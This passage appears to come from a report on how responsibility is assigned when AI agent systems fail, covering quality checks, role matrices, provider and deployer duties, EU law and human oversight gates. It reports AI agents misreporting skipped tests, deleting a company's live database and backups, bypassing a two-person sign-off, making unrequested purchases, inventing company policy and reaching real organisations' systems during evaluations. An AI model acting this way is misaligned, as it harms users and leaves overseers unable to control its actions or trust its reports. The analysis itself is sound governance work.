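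In the third version, the tests include a late payment, and the quality agent has always run that test. The night before the check, the provider replaces the model behind the quality agent, and the new model reports that all the tests passed although it skipped that one. The provider is now the first party to examine. To support attributing the failure to the provider, the shop should use its version records to repeat the check many times on both models. The test lead keeps part of the responsibility if the provider announced the change and the shop could have tested the new model first. Contract and law determine how much of the loss the provider must bear.

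In the fourth version, a quality agent finds the fault and records it in a long report. The approval screen shows the engineer only a green tick and a two-line summary, and the engineer approves. The approval was a cause of the loss, but the engineer did not know about the fault and had little reason to suspect it. The shop should first examine whoever decided what the screen shows. If the full report was one click away, and the engineer had the time and an instruction to read it, the engineer is more responsible.

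In the last version, the engineer sees the fault and reports it. The head of the product reads that customers who pay late will lose their money, but releases the change anyway to be ready for a weekend sale. The head of the product owns this failure, and meets the stricter standard of intention and culpability more clearly than anyone else in the five versions, having known the facts and chosen freely. If the shop disciplined the test lead instead, the next test lead would learn to stop reporting faults.

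The earliest decisive error is the same coding mistake in every version from the second onwards. A tool that looked only for that error would return the same step each time, but the shop would need to start with a different party in each version.

### What a pass from the quality role means

An organisation can tell a planning failure from a quality failure only if somebody wrote down the criteria before the work began. Otherwise the product manager can claim that the tests should have covered late payments, and the test lead can claim that nobody asked for that.

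*If You Want Coherence, Orchestrate a Team of Rivals* (Vijayaraghavan, Jayachandran and colleagues, 2026) describes a commercial system for financial analysis. A planning agent writes a plan with acceptance criteria, and work starts only after the user approves the plan. Other agents then write and run code, and critic agents compare the results with the criteria. Each critic has a veto, and no agent can approve its own work. After a rejection, the same agents try again under the same plan, and the user becomes involved only if they keep failing.

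Across 522 sessions with real users, the critics passed 130 at the first attempt. Of the other 392, the system recovered 344 after criticism of the code or charts. A final critic, which also considers what the user wanted, recovered 7 of the remaining 48. Users rejected the output of the other 41, or 7.9 percent of all sessions.

The system also did better than a single agent on an invoice task with a known answer, getting it right in 18 of 20 runs compared with 6 of 10. When Vijayaraghavan and colleagues asked the single agent to verify five of its correct answers, it changed three to wrong ones. The samples are very small, but the results are a reason not to let an agent check its own work.

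The 92.1 percent success rate may be too high, because it counts every session that the user did not reject, including any with errors that both the critics and the user missed. The researchers also work for the company that built the system. Nobody measured how often the critics rejected good work, so some of the 392 sessions may have had nothing wrong with them. In those sessions, the extra attempts used 38.6 percent of the computing credits.

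Vijayaraghavan and colleagues attribute the 41 rejected sessions to ambiguous requests, matters of taste and unusual cases, such as an odd fiscal-year boundary. When a request is ambiguous, the agents may correctly carry out an instruction that did not express what the user meant. That is mainly a planning failure, and more critics checking against the same criteria would be unlikely to find it. The user approved the plan, so they share responsibility for an omission that was visible in it.

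In other fields, no test can show that the work is right. Zhu, Wang and Zhang (2026) address this problem in *pAI-Econ-claude*, which describes a system that helps economists develop theoretical models. They list five kinds of mistake: choosing the wrong family of models, proving something trivial, leaving gaps in a proof, overstating what a result means, and citing unreliable sources. Most of the system's nine gates check for one or two of these. Passing a gate means only that it did not find the mistakes it checks for, because such a checker, in their words, "may diagnose and may not certify". When a gate flags a possible mistake, the work pauses, and the researcher can send it back, edit it, end the run, or override the gate and record a reason.

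This design makes responsibility easier to trace. If a false claim about a market survives, an investigator should look at the gate that compares the model with reality, not the gate for proofs. An override also leaves a record of who decided to continue.

Zhu and colleagues compared the system with ordinary use of the same model on five tasks. Two evaluators, a human economist and a language model, preferred the gated version in four. In the clearest case, the request falsely described the American candy market as a monopoly. The ungated model accepted this, but the reality gate rejected it. The researcher agreed with the rejection, and the final paper modelled two competing firms.

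On a task about human capital, the gates flagged the relevant risks, but the decisive errors remained, and both evaluators preferred the ungated paper. People can therefore trust work too much because it passed a gate, or even because the gate raised a warning. Five tasks are too few to show how often this happens. The gated version also received more help from a human expert and used 4.6 to 18 times as much of the subscription's usage allowance, so the comparison does not isolate the effect of the gates.

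### Checkers that share a blind spot

A check adds little if the checker tends to make the same mistakes as the worker. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) finds that language models' errors are correlated, and more strongly so when the models share a developer or base architecture, or are more accurate. *When Does a Second Model Help?* (2026) cites a figure from one leaderboard, where two models that were both wrong chose the same wrong answer about 60 percent of the time. If a question has three wrong options, two wrong guesses made at random would match a third of the time.

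The usual advice is to take the checker from another provider, as Vijayaraghavan and colleagues do, but the evidence for this is mixed. *When Does a Second Model Help?* measured the overlap between two reviews of the same work as the number of defects both found divided by the number either found. The overlap was 52.2 percent for two reviews by the same model and 37 to 46 percent for reviews by different models. A different model therefore tends to add more new findings, but the difference is modest, and overlap in findings doesn't directly measure shared errors.

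*Agreement Overstates Evidence* (2026) reports a less encouraging result for language models that judge which of two responses is better. It finds that judges from different providers are about as correlated as judges from the same provider. If eight of ten judges agree but three of the eight share a blind spot, their agreement is weaker evidence than eight independent votes. *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026) finds that language models and another, cheaper kind of judge tend to err on the same cases. Its data cannot show whether this comes from shared training, from unstated scoring conventions, or partly from disagreement among the human raters who supplied the correct scores.

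The evidence that a shared developer makes errors more similar comes mainly from multiple-choice questions, while the evidence that it makes little difference comes from judgments of preference, so both findings may be right. A company may benefit from using a checker from another provider, but it should measure the benefit on its own work before treating two agents' approvals as independent checks.

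Using a different model also solves only part of the problem. Wang and Liu distinguish four kinds of independence: a checker may use a different model or method, have different information, apply different criteria, or answer to a different person. A quality agent given only the plan's criteria would probably have missed the late payments whoever supplied its model, but a tester working from the contract with the bank would have had a much better chance of catching them.

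When a quality agent misses an error because it shares the worker agent's blind spot, the test lead should look first at the person who chose the quality agent and decided what it could read and which criteria it applied. That person is a sensible first candidate for responsibility under the negligence standard, because the research on correlated errors is now extensive enough for them to foresee the problem.

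### Accountable people who cannot stop the work

Naming someone as accountable is only useful if that person controls the activity. In the bank's matrix, the business manager is accountable for every individual loan. Pitkäranta and Pitkäranta's list of permissions lets this manager change targets, approve or reject versions of the model, and watch its results on a dashboard, but it doesn't mention any power to stop or reverse a single loan. The list also conflicts with the matrix on deployment. It gives the chief credit officer the final sign-off, but in the matrix that officer is only informed.

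The Pitkärantas name the lack of reliable kill switches as one reason for their design, but none of the eight rows covers an emergency stop. The matrix in *Agentic Architecture of Information Systems. The AAM/5C Model* (2026) has a row for one. The person who sets the agents' objectives and limits is accountable for the stop, and the chief information security officer and a policy auditor are also responsible for it. Another row makes two people accountable for putting a new policy into use, because both must sign. Two signatures may make a bad policy less likely, but if they approve one anyway, each signatory can say they relied on the other. *Never compromise with vulnerabilities* (2025), a survey of AI governance, warns that shared responsibility can become an "accountability vacuum" in this way. It also recommends that a matrix name owners for incident response, redress to users and notifying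 regulators.

Koch and Wellbrock (2026), in *The Integrator Advantage*, propose a simpler matrix for small companies. The business owner answers for the quality of the agent's work, the security owner for its permissions, the IT or security owner for incidents, and management for the decision to use the agent more widely. This puts most duties close to the people who have the relevant tools. Koch and Wellbrock also warn against using employees as "liability buffers", who are held responsible for an agent's work without the time or authority to correct it. Their proposal is conceptual, and they report no trial of it.

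Wang and Liu identify another limit of role matrices, which may record who is accountable without showing whether somebody else can overrule that person. They suggest comparing the formal rules with the technical permissions and with what people actually do. If the three conflict, nobody should treat a change as validly accepted until the organisation has resolved the conflict. The mismatch between the bank's permissions and its matrix would count as such a conflict. An investigator can make the same comparison after a failure, using the settings in force on the day.

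### Domains left without an owner

Even a matrix that was right when managers drew it up can become wrong when someone leaves. If the shop's "payments owner" resigns, the matrix still appears to assign the role to someone. Wang and Liu distinguish a missing owner from one who has not yet decided. The change waits for an undecided owner, but if nobody validly holds the role, it fails the check on responsibility, however good the code is. The shop then has to appoint someone before it can continue.

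They also ask whether a successor could take over, which would mean identifying the current version, obtaining the permissions, stopping any risky agents and restoring the service. This depends on what the previous owner wrote down. An agent that handled most of the daily work may make the handover harder, because its owner had less need to learn or record the details.

*Governed AI-Agent Coordination for Dementia Care* (2026) has a useful rule that when a service is unavailable or a task passes between organisations, the obligation continues until a receiving role accepts it. Dignum and Dignum's supervising duty has a similar effect when a worker fails. An employee who has left the company can't keep an obligation, so the shop would need to add a rule that the obligation passes to the employee's manager until a successor accepts it.

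Outside companies, finding the person responsible can be harder, and sometimes impossible. *A Pragmatic View of AI Personhood* (2025) points out that an agent may keep operating after its owner has died, and that its controllers may hide behind anonymous companies.

A domain can also lack an owner from the start. *Compliant with Local Controls, Collectively Discriminatory* (2026) considers financial firms in which every agent obeys its own controls but the combined result still discriminates, and often no one person answers for that result. The paper's remedy is to trace every collective outcome to a capability of the firm, and every capability to a RACI pattern and a named role. Handling the late payments likewise belonged to neither the order service nor the payment service. If the shop's matrix had rows only for those two services, each could have had an accountable person while nobody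 answered for the customers who paid late. The matrix would have needed another row, with one named person accountable for making sure that everyone who pays receives either an order or a refund.

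## Failures that cross the line between provider and deploying organisation

A company can name an owner for every part of its own work and still suffer a failure that begins elsewhere. The provider and the deploying organisation each control a different part of the system, and so do any companies between them. An integrator connects the model to a customer's tools and data, and an evaluator builds the environment in which an agent is tested.

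| Party | What it usually controls | What it usually cannot change |
|---|---|---|
| Provider | Training, model versions, built-in safeguards, default settings | The customer's permissions, data and business rules |
| Integrator | Connections to tools, the software around the model, approval screens | The model itself, and what the customer does after the handover |
| Evaluator | The test environment and its network connections | The model, and how anyone uses it after the test |
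| Deploying organisation | The task, data, permissions, monitoring and human gates | The model's behaviour and the timing of its updates |

In practice, these divisions are not always clear. Reid and colleagues report that some suppliers send their own engineers to adapt an agent inside the customer's systems. If such an engineer gives the agent too many permissions and the customer's administrator accepts the settings, either company could have prevented the mistake.

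A failure may also depend on contributions from several parties. *When AI Agents Act on Our Behalf* (Wang, Zhu et al., 2026) describes an agent that deleted the live database of a company called PocketOS, along with its backups, in about nine seconds. Cursor made the agent, which ran on one of Anthropic's Claude models. During a routine task, the agent used an access token for the hosting service Railway that was meant for managing web domains but also allowed it to delete live data. The model generated a destructive command, Cursor's software let it through, the token allowed more than its purpose required, and PocketOS let the agent work where it could reach the token. If any one of these had been different, the database would probably have survived.

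### What 695 incidents show about configuration

Wang and colleagues studied what forms failures take when people work with agents, and how those forms change as agents do more on their own. They searched 3,754 records in two public collections, the AIAAIC repository and the AI Incident Database, by product name, tag and title. This gave 979 candidates, including 29 duplicates. They checked the rest against the original news reports and excluded 255, for example because the system was not a deployed agent or had caused no actual harm, which left 695 records.

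Two of the researchers described what had gone wrong in 200 randomly chosen incidents from this set and grouped the descriptions into failure modes. The whole team then revised the modes over more than sixteen rounds. The final list has 12 modes in three stages: while the agent is working, after something has gone wrong, and over a long period of use. They include limited visibility, insufficient control, no timely intervention and no effective repair.

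The researchers also coded how independently each agent acted. In 453 incidents, a person was involved in every contribution the agent made ("low autonomy"). In the other 242, the agent acted alone between points of human involvement ("high autonomy"). Two coders working separately on 139 incidents agreed well. Their Cohen's kappa, which uses the same scale as Krippendorff's alpha, was 0.95 for autonomy and 0.74 to 0.93 for the failure modes.

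All 12 modes occurred at both low and high autonomy, but in different forms. At low autonomy, an error was usually text that a person could still reject, while at high autonomy it was often a purchase or deletion that had already happened. Of the 60 incidents in which people could see the failure but had no time to stop it, 54 involved high autonomy.

Wang and colleagues conclude that what users can see, stop and undo depends not only on the model but also on how much the agent does between points of human involvement, whether any of those points comes before the consequential step, and whether the action is reversible. Someone decides all of this at deployment. When a journalist asked OpenAI's agent Operator to find cheap eggs, it bought a dozen with his card, whereas an agent that could only report would have given him a list.

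They infer that whoever configured the deployment is partly responsible, which is right, but that may be the provider rather than the customer. OpenAI, the provider of Operator, designed the agent and set the points at which it asks for confirmation. In another incident, Amazon was both the provider and the deploying organisation. Its coding agent Kiro inherited an engineer's elevated permissions, bypassed a rule that two people must sign off changes, and took a cloud service in China offline for about 13 hours. An investigator therefore has to find out who chose each setting and whether the customer could have changed it.

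The study gives good reason to investigate the configuration after a failure, but it does not measure how much configuration matters compared with the model. Nobody ran the same model on the same task under two configurations, although Wang and colleagues recommend that evaluators do this. The high-autonomy incidents are mostly recent, so the comparison is partly between older and newer systems. The search also missed many incidents. Of 280 randomly sampled records that it had passed over, 23 met the criteria, which implies that the two collections hold roughly 230 more such incidents. None of the 23 needed a new failure mode.

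### Work that moves and responsibility that stays

*Redrawing the AI Map* (Hydari and Muzaffar, 2026) distinguishes two boundaries. The interface boundary is where a user makes a request and software routes the work. The accountability boundary is where the evidence, review, sign-off and responsibility are. Agents make it easy to move the interface boundary by sending work to another company, but the accountability boundary can move with it only under certain conditions.

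Hydari and Muzaffar derive three strategies from two factors. The first is verification cost, meaning what it takes to find out whether an output is correct, complete and defensible. The second is responsibility transferability, meaning how far a contract, a professional rule or normal practice lets another organisation take over the obligation to stand behind the output.

| Conditions | Predicted strategy | Example |
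|---|---|---|
| Output is cheap to check and responsibility can move | Component: buy the task as an outside service | Extracting data from standard forms |
| Output is costly to check, or responsibility cannot move | Integrated: keep evidence, review and sign-off inside | The conclusion of an audit |
| A mixture of both kinds of task | Dual-track: buy the simple parts and keep the core | Outside citation checks for a legal opinion that the firm signs |

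Either condition in the second row is enough. A law firm might be able to verify every citation in a brief at almost no cost, but the lawyer who files the brief would still be responsible for it.

The shop could safely use an outside agent to read delivery addresses from order forms, because errors are easy to spot and the agent's supplier could pay for them. But the shop should keep the records and make the final decision on whether a customer who paid late gets a refund, because it owes that customer an order or the money no matter whose software is used.

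Hydari and Muzaffar also describe what happens when a company hands a task of this second kind to an outside agent anyway. Suppose an employee types an instruction telling the agent to refund late payments only if they are under €50. This is a business rule, but it has no owner, version history or test. After a year of such instructions, nobody at the company could list the rules it applies to its customers, although the company would still answer for them. Hydari and Muzaffar call the accumulated work of finding, testing and reconciling these rules "rule debt".

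The division of responsibility between provider and deploying organisation can change. Certification, warranties and insurance make responsibility easier to transfer, and a bad failure can lead customers to demand that the company take back review and sign-off.

The theory is conceptual, with illustrations from fields such as auditing and medicine. It would be hard to refute with a single case, because if a company outsources a task it should have kept, that counts as the company's mistake ("boundary misconfiguration") rather than as evidence against the theory. Only a comparison of many companies could test it. Still, it gives a deploying organisation two sensible questions to answer before signing a contract: whether it can check the output, and who will have to answer if the output is wrong.

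### Controls that several organisations have to share

Reid and colleagues sort deployments into three tiers by the least governance that any two interacting agents share. In the first, one organisation governs every agent. In the second, several organisations deploy agents under a shared agreement, as in a marketplace. In the third, agents meet on the open internet with no common authority. An organisation can fix most problems alone in the first tier, but it is less able to do so in the second and less still in the third.

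When agents from two companies interact, each company logs its own side, and an investigator may be unable to join the logs. Reid and colleagues call this a broken attribution chain. They recommend a shared identity system that links every agent to a verifiable party, a common log that reveals tampering, and a signed record from each participant of what its agents did. As with signed approvals, the signature does not prove that the record is true.

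In one example, a company's agent is negotiating to buy servers through a marketplace. The company authorises it to spend $20,000, realises that it meant $10,000, and corrects the limit during the negotiation. The agent checked its limit only at the start, so it agrees to a price above the new one. If both agents belonged to the same company, a manager could cancel the order. But the seller is another business, which may already be acting on the deal, so the buyer has to use the marketplace's dispute process. The buyer was at fault for setting the wrong limit and for building an agent that didn't check it again. But the marketplace could have limited the damage by requiring both agents to confirm the terms, or by allowing a cooling-off period.

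Participants can also agree on the meaning of important terms. If the bank uses "paid" to mean that the customer has authorised the payment, and the shop uses it to mean that the money has arrived, their agents could all work correctly and still lose an order. Reid and colleagues suggest that participants also agree to test jointly, share incident reports and make a joint plan for data leaks.

All this requires the other parties to cooperate. A large provider has little reason to open its logs to one small shop. Reid and colleagues also warn that incompatible vendor standards could make shared identity systems harder to build. They present their controls as options for organisations and do not claim that any particular set is sufficient.

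### Who answered for the test environments of 2026

Several evaluations in 2026 show what can happen when the boundaries are unclear. In each, a company tested its agents' cybersecurity skills in an environment meant to keep them away from real targets, but the agents reached real organisations' systems. *From Reactive Containment to Proactive Assurance* (Raftari, 2026) compares the OpenAI, Anthropic and Google cases, drawing mostly on the companies' own accounts and news reports.

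| | OpenAI and Hugging Face | Anthropic | Google |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who set up the environment | OpenAI | A third party, which misconfigured it | Irregular, an outside firm, conducted the evaluation |
| Who monitored | OpenAI | Anthropic reviewed the sessions afterwards | Unclear, since Raftari found no technical report from Google |
| Who gave notice | OpenAI disclosed its involvement on 21 July | Anthropic disclosed three incidents on 30 July and a fourth on 9 September | Google said that the three organisations had received notice |
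| What the company acknowledged | That its own agents were involved | The misconfiguration, and problems in its own models | That Gemini had accessed the three organisations' systems |

Responsibility is easiest to assign in OpenAI's case because one company was provider, deploying organisation and evaluator. OpenAI stressed that the agents were running without the safeguards of its public products, but it chose to run them that way and remains responsible. Monitoring was also OpenAI's job. One of its teams had noticed forbidden internet access by 26 May, and its monitoring picked up suspicious activity on 27 June, but nobody stopped the evaluation. OpenAI linked its agents to the attack on Hugging Face only on 20 July. By then, according to the technical report that OpenAI published in August, Hugging Face had already disclosed the attack.

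In Anthropic's first three incidents, the third party's environment gave the models a live internet connection, while the models' instructions described an offline simulation. The third party made the configuration error, but Anthropic had chosen to test the models without their usual safeguards and could have checked that the environment matched the instructions. Anthropic has since added such a check before evaluations begin.

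The model's behaviour also mattered. One of Anthropic's internal research models stopped when it recognised that its target was real, while other models carried on. Anthropic identified motivated reasoning and a willingness to take harmful actions for a narrow goal as alignment problems in its models. This is a reason to put less emphasis on configuration than Wang and colleagues do. Even when an outside firm's mistake makes a failure possible, the provider can still be responsible for what its model does next.

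Google's vice-president of security engineering said that Gemini had treated the websites as part of the test, and the company emphasised that Gemini stopped in all three instances. According to Raftari, it stopped only after gaining access. Public accounts do not show whether Google or Irregular was responsible for checking the internet connection, so dividing the blame between them would be premature.

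The duty to notify should generally fall on whoever holds the records, because the affected organisation may not know that anything has happened. Anthropic reviewed 141,006 sessions but missed an incident from January because it had left some sessions out. Google judged that the incidents caused no damage and initially did not disclose them publicly. The organisation whose systems the agent entered can better judge whether there was damage, but only if someone tells it about the incident.

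### Provider and deployer duties under the EU AI Act

The EU's AI Act gives separate duties to the provider of an AI system and to its deployer (roughly, the deploying organisation). Its most detailed rules cover high-risk systems, such as those used for hiring or credit scoring. The bank's loan software discussed earlier would probably count as high-risk, but the shop's order system probably would not.

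These rules do not bind anyone yet. They were due to apply from 2 August 2026, but the EU postponed them in the Digital Omnibus on AI, an amending regulation that came into force on 27 July 2026, as the law firm Cooley notes. The trade association Leaseurope gives the new dates as 2 December 2027 for stand-alone systems and 2 August 2028 for systems embedded in products.

Once the EU AI Act's obligations apply, the provider will have to assess risks, write instructions for use, monitor the system after sale and report serious incidents to the authorities. Under Article 14, it must also design the system so that people can understand its limits, override its output and stop it. *Article 26* requires the deployer to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support, but lets it organise how they carry out the measures the provider has indicated. The European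 Commission's summary of *Article 26* also lists duties to follow the instructions, monitor the system, manage input data, keep logs for at least six months, and tell the provider and the authorities about risks and incidents.

An investigator can therefore reasonably divide a failure of oversight between the provider and the deployer. The provider failed in its design duty if the system had no means of stopping a decision, while the deployer failed if there was a stop button but it assigned someone without the authority to press it. To prove that its oversight was real, a deployer will need more than an organisational chart. IAPP, an association of privacy professionals, lists a named reviewer, that person's authority, the event that triggers intervention, an escalation route and a record of what happened.

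Under Article 25, a deployer becomes a provider if it puts its own name on a high-risk system already on the market, substantially modifies such a system, or changes the purpose of another system so that it becomes high-risk. A bank that turns a general-purpose model into a credit-scoring agent could therefore take on a provider's heavier duties, although it has no control over the model's training.

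Providers of the most capable general-purpose models already have a separate duty to report serious incidents to the AI Office, the Commission's AI regulator. The Omnibus also expands that office's enforcement role, according to the law firm Orrick's *EU AI Act Update* (2026). But the Act mainly sets rules for authorities to enforce and contains no general right to compensation. The Commission proposed an AI liability directive in 2022 and withdrew it in 2025, so people who suffer a loss must rely on other law.

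### Defective products

The main EU law on compensation is the new Product Liability Directive, *Directive (EU) 2024/2853* (2024). It applies to products that reach the market or enter service after 8 December 2026. The *Corrigendum to Directive (EU) 2024/2853* (2026), published in the Official Journal of the European Union, corrected this date from 9 December. Older products stay under the 1985 directive.

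The new directive treats software as a product and, as DataGuidance points out, AI developers as manufacturers. An injured person must prove a defect, damage and a causal link, but not that the manufacturer was careless. If the manufacturer fails to disclose relevant evidence after a court orders it to, the court must presume that the product was defective unless the manufacturer proves otherwise. This gives providers a strong reason to keep usable records.

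A manufacturer can normally defend itself by showing that the defect probably arose after the product reached the market. The compliance firm IBF Solutions explains that the manufacturer loses this defence if it kept control over the product, for example if it failed to supply an update needed for safety. This rule fits AI models well because a provider that can replace a model overnight has kept a great deal of control. But a company that substantially modifies a product outside the original manufacturer's control can itself become liable as a manufacturer. If several companies are liable for the same damage, the injured person can claim the full amount from any of them.

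However, the directive compensates only natural persons, and only for death, injury, damage to property and loss of data, excluding property and data used for professional purposes. PocketOS could not use it to claim for its database, and neither could the shop's late-paying customers, because they lost only money. The directive might cover another incident in Wang and colleagues' collection, in which Anthropic's agent Claude Cowork reportedly deleted about 15 years of a family's photographs while tidying a desktop. If the product had been released after the new date, the family could bring a claim, but they would still have to show that the agent was defective.

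### Moffatt v. Air Canada

Customers who lose only money usually have to rely on contract, consumer law or negligence. The best-known decision about a company's automated agent is *Moffatt v. Air Canada*, from a small-claims tribunal in British Columbia in February 2024.

Jake Moffatt needed to fly after a grandmother's death and asked the chatbot on Air Canada's website about reduced fares for bereaved relatives. The chatbot replied that a customer could buy a ticket and apply for the reduction within 90 days. But the airline did not allow applications after travel, a rule given on another page of its website. Moffatt bought the tickets and applied for the reduction, and the airline refused.

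Air Canada argued that it was not liable for information from its agents or representatives, including a chatbot. The tribunal took this to mean that the chatbot was a separate legal entity responsible for its own actions. It rejected that argument because the chatbot was part of the airline's website, and the airline was responsible for everything on the site. The tribunal found Air Canada liable for negligent misrepresentation. The airline owed its customer, Moffatt, a duty of care and had not taken reasonable care to make the chatbot accurate, and Moffatt lost money by reasonably relying on the chatbot's answer. The tribunal also found that customers did not have to check one part of the website against another. It awarded Moffatt about 650 Canadian dollars in damages, plus interest and fees.

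The decision does not bind other courts, but its reasoning would extend easily to agents with more power than a chatbot. A company that lets an agent speak or act for it will find it hard to tell customers that the agent alone was responsible. Cursor had a similar problem when its support agent, which signed its replies "Sam", invented a rule limiting customers to one device at a time. Customers took this for company policy, and some reportedly cancelled their subscriptions.

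*Moffatt* does not address the relation between the deploying organisation and its suppliers. No supplier was a party to the case, so the tribunal had no reason to ask whether someone else's model had caused the error, or whether the airline could recover its loss from a supplier. Recovery usually depends on the contract.

### What a contract can move

Standard terms for AI models usually resemble those for other cloud software. The provider does not promise that outputs will be correct, makes the customer responsible for checking them, and limits its own liability, often to about what the customer paid in the previous year. As an exception, many providers agree to defend the customer against copyright claims. Large customers can sometimes negotiate better terms.

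Under such terms, most of the loss from a faulty model stays with the deploying organisation. In one version of the late payments, the provider replaced the model behind the quality agent and the new model skipped a test. If the shop paid the provider €20,000 a year and lost €150,000, such a cap would leave the shop with at least €130,000 of the loss, even if it could prove that the provider was entirely at fault.

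A contract between two companies also has limited effect on anyone else. Under the Product Liability Directive, a manufacturer cannot exclude its liability to an injured person by contract, but a business can give up its right to recover compensation it has paid from a very small company that supplied a software component. In *Moffatt*, a contract between Air Canada and a supplier might have determined who finally paid, but it would not have changed whom the customer could sue.

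The AI Act will require the provider of a high-risk system to have a written agreement with the companies that supply its tools and components, setting out the information and technical access the provider needs to comply with the Act. This partly closes the gap noted earlier, in which the Act leaves out the developers of agents' tools. The consolidated text, reproduced in Eduverse's *Obligations of providers and deployers*, also provides for free, voluntary model contract terms. The requirement for a written agreement doesn't cover an ordinary shop that buys an agent, so the shop has to ask for what it needs. The most useful clauses would give it notice before the provider changes a model, access to the logs after a failure, and prompt warning of incidents elsewhere. Without the first two, the shop might never be able to show that the new model had skipped the test.

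## When the person at a human gate can be held responsible

Whatever a deploying organisation recovers from its provider, it still has to decide who answers for its own part in a failure. The person who approved the work is the easiest to identify, because the log records their name and the time. But whether they can fairly be held responsible depends on what they could see and do when they approved it.

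### Ability, authority and responsibility

Cavalcante Siebert, Lupetti and colleagues (2021), in *Meaningful human control*, adopt a principle from Flemisch and colleagues' work on human-machine systems. A person's ability to control a system should be no smaller than their authority over it, and their authority should be no smaller than their responsibility for it:

$$\text{ability}\ \ge\ \text{authority}\ \ge\ \text{responsibility}$$

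Nobody measures ability, authority and responsibility on a common scale, so the formula is more useful as a rule about tasks. People should have authority only over tasks they can perform, and should be responsible only for tasks they have the authority to perform. Ability includes skill, knowledge, tools and time. If a self-driving car alerts its driver only at the last second, the driver has full authority over the steering wheel but little ability to avoid the crash.

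The shop could break either half of the rule. An engineer may have the authority to reject any change but only twenty seconds to look at it, which is too little time to judge it. A tester may understand a fault perfectly but lack the authority to do more than leave a comment. If the shop makes either of them answer for the release, it creates a responsibility mismatch, in which the person held responsible lacks the authority, information, tools or time to control the outcome. Gaube, Langer and colleagues (2026), in *Keeping an Eye on AI*, warn that such arrangements create an illusion of human control.

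Cavalcante Siebert and colleagues describe a manager who has the final say over hiring but merely signs off the recommendations of an AI system that scores video interviews. They rightly argue that final authority alone does not put the manager in control, but whether the manager can be held responsible also depends on why they only sign. If the company supplies a list of names and scores with no explanation, the manager has no way to judge the recommendations, so the principle excuses the manager. It does not excuse a manager who has access to the interviews and time to watch a few but doesn't.

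### Tracking and tracing

The principle belongs to a wider theory of "meaningful human control", a phrase from debates about autonomous weapons. The philosophers Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven gave the theory two conditions. Under the tracking condition, a system's behaviour must respond to the relevant human reasons, as a thermometer responds to temperature but not humidity. Under the tracing condition, at least one person who designs or uses the system must properly understand what it can do, both technically and morally.

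The shop's order system fails the first condition. The shop's reason for having the system is to get orders to customers who pay, but the code responds only to whether the payment arrived within the limit. The system may also fail the second condition if nobody who designed or ran it knew that the bank could confirm a payment late.

Cavalcante Siebert and colleagues want an investigator to be able to inspect the tracing condition, so they ask for two links between people and outcomes. The backward link connects any consequence to the human decisions that led to it. The forward link requires anyone making a morally important decision to know at the time that they are responsible for what follows, even if an agent carries the decision out. A signed approval supplies part of the backward link but does little to establish the forward one. An engineer who thinks the click only confirms that the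 tests ran does not know that the shop will later treat it as a judgment about customers' money.

Someone who approves actions one at a time can also miss a failure that only shows across several actions. *Anticipatory Human Oversight of Agentic AI* (Baum, Kiener and colleagues, 2026) describes an agent that manages a research-group leader's correspondence. The agent declines meetings, each time for a good reason, such as a slot already taken. Over a week, most of the refusals go to students who want supervision, because students tend to ask at short notice. The leader would object to this pattern, but nobody could have seen it in any one refusal.

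So if an assistant had approved each refusal, the assistant would not be the natural person to hold responsible for the pattern. Gaube and colleagues distinguish real-time oversight (correcting single outputs) from systemic oversight (studying many outputs together and changing the system). They add a third layer for compliance with rules and contracts. An organisation that has people only at the real-time layer should look for whoever is responsible for such a pattern among those who designed the oversight.

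### Four conditions a gate can fail

*On the Quest for Effectiveness in Human Oversight* (Sterz, Hermanns and colleagues, 2024) sets out four conditions that a person must meet to oversee a system effectively, that is, to reduce its risks. Jarmak turns these conditions into questions about a gate in operation, and the tests below build on those questions.

| Condition | What the reviewer needs | Test, on a copy of the running system | The gate fails if |
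|---|---|---|---|
| Causal power | A way to stop or change the action | Reject one change and let the request for another time out | Either change still goes through, by any route |
| Epistemic access | Enough knowledge of the situation, the risks and the possible interventions | Plant a known fault, then give competent reviewers the usual screen and the usual time | They cannot find out what the change would do |
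| Self-control | Freedom to choose any available action and carry it out | Ask for more time, or leave the request unanswered | Silence counts as approval, or the reviewer cannot get enough time to judge |
| Fitting intentions | The intention to reduce the risk that the gate exists for | Ask reviewers which risk they are checking, and see which files they open | They are checking for something else, or have a reason to let this risk pass |

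Each organisation would have to decide for itself how fully a gate must meet the four conditions set out by Sterz and colleagues, who argue for them from philosophy, psychology and law. No experiment has shown that a gate meeting all four prevents a given share of failures. Sterz and colleagues also treat effectiveness as a matter of degree, so a reviewer may know enough to approve a colour change on a website but not a change to payments.

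Causal power requires a real option. Sterz and colleagues use the term "pseudo-options" for cases like a broken stop button, or a workplace where nobody acts on the reviewer's reports. An option can be unattractive and still be real. For example, a button that halts a whole production line gives its operator causal power, even though pressing it would be expensive.

The definition of epistemic access requires that the person actually has sufficient knowledge, so it would excuse a reviewer who never opens the report, as would the intention standard discussed earlier. The test in the table is better because it depends on what the reviewer could have learned from the available material in the available time.

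Self-control can fail without anyone forcing a decision. Sterz and colleagues mention severe lack of sleep, and a job so uneventful that a normal person's mind will wander. A harder case is the reviewer who stops checking because the system has been right for months. Psychologists call this "learned carelessness", and Sterz and colleagues say it could count as a problem of self-control or of intentions. The classification affects who answers for a failure, because the reviewer's responsibility shrinks and the job designer's grows if no normal person could have stayed attentive. A reviewer who could have paid attention but stopped bothering remains responsible.

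That follows because only the first three conditions bear on moral responsibility. Sterz and colleagues sum up their view as "Effectiveness = Moral Responsibility + Fitting Intentions". A reviewer who understood the fault and could have stopped it, but didn't care, is fully responsible even though they were useless as a safeguard.

Organisations often create poor intentions in their reviewers. A hiring manager's duty to find the best candidates can conflict with the duty to check the software for unfairness. Reviewers who have to file a report each time they overrule the software may stop overruling it. *Design Considerations for Human Oversight of AI* (2025), a study based on co-design workshops, suggests that more motivating work could make suitable intentions more likely, though it cannot prevent ill will.

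People who oversee a system seem to notice when they lack a real choice. In *Don't blame me* (2026), participants without a meaningful choice felt less knowledgeable than the others and saw a weaker causal link between themselves and a drone crash. The theory treats both knowledge and causal influence as necessary for responsibility, though participants' feelings about them don't settle who was responsible.

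Several parties can meet the conditions at once. If the reviewer and the deploying organisation could both have recognised and prevented a harm, both are responsible for it, and the reviewer's signature does not release the organisation.

### Mechanical and attentional gates

Jarmak distinguishes two kinds of gate. A mechanical gate is software that blocks an action until some condition holds, such as a valid signature. An attentional gate shows a person evidence and requires a decision. An instruction in an agent's memory to wait for approval is neither, because nothing stops the agent if it doesn't follow it.

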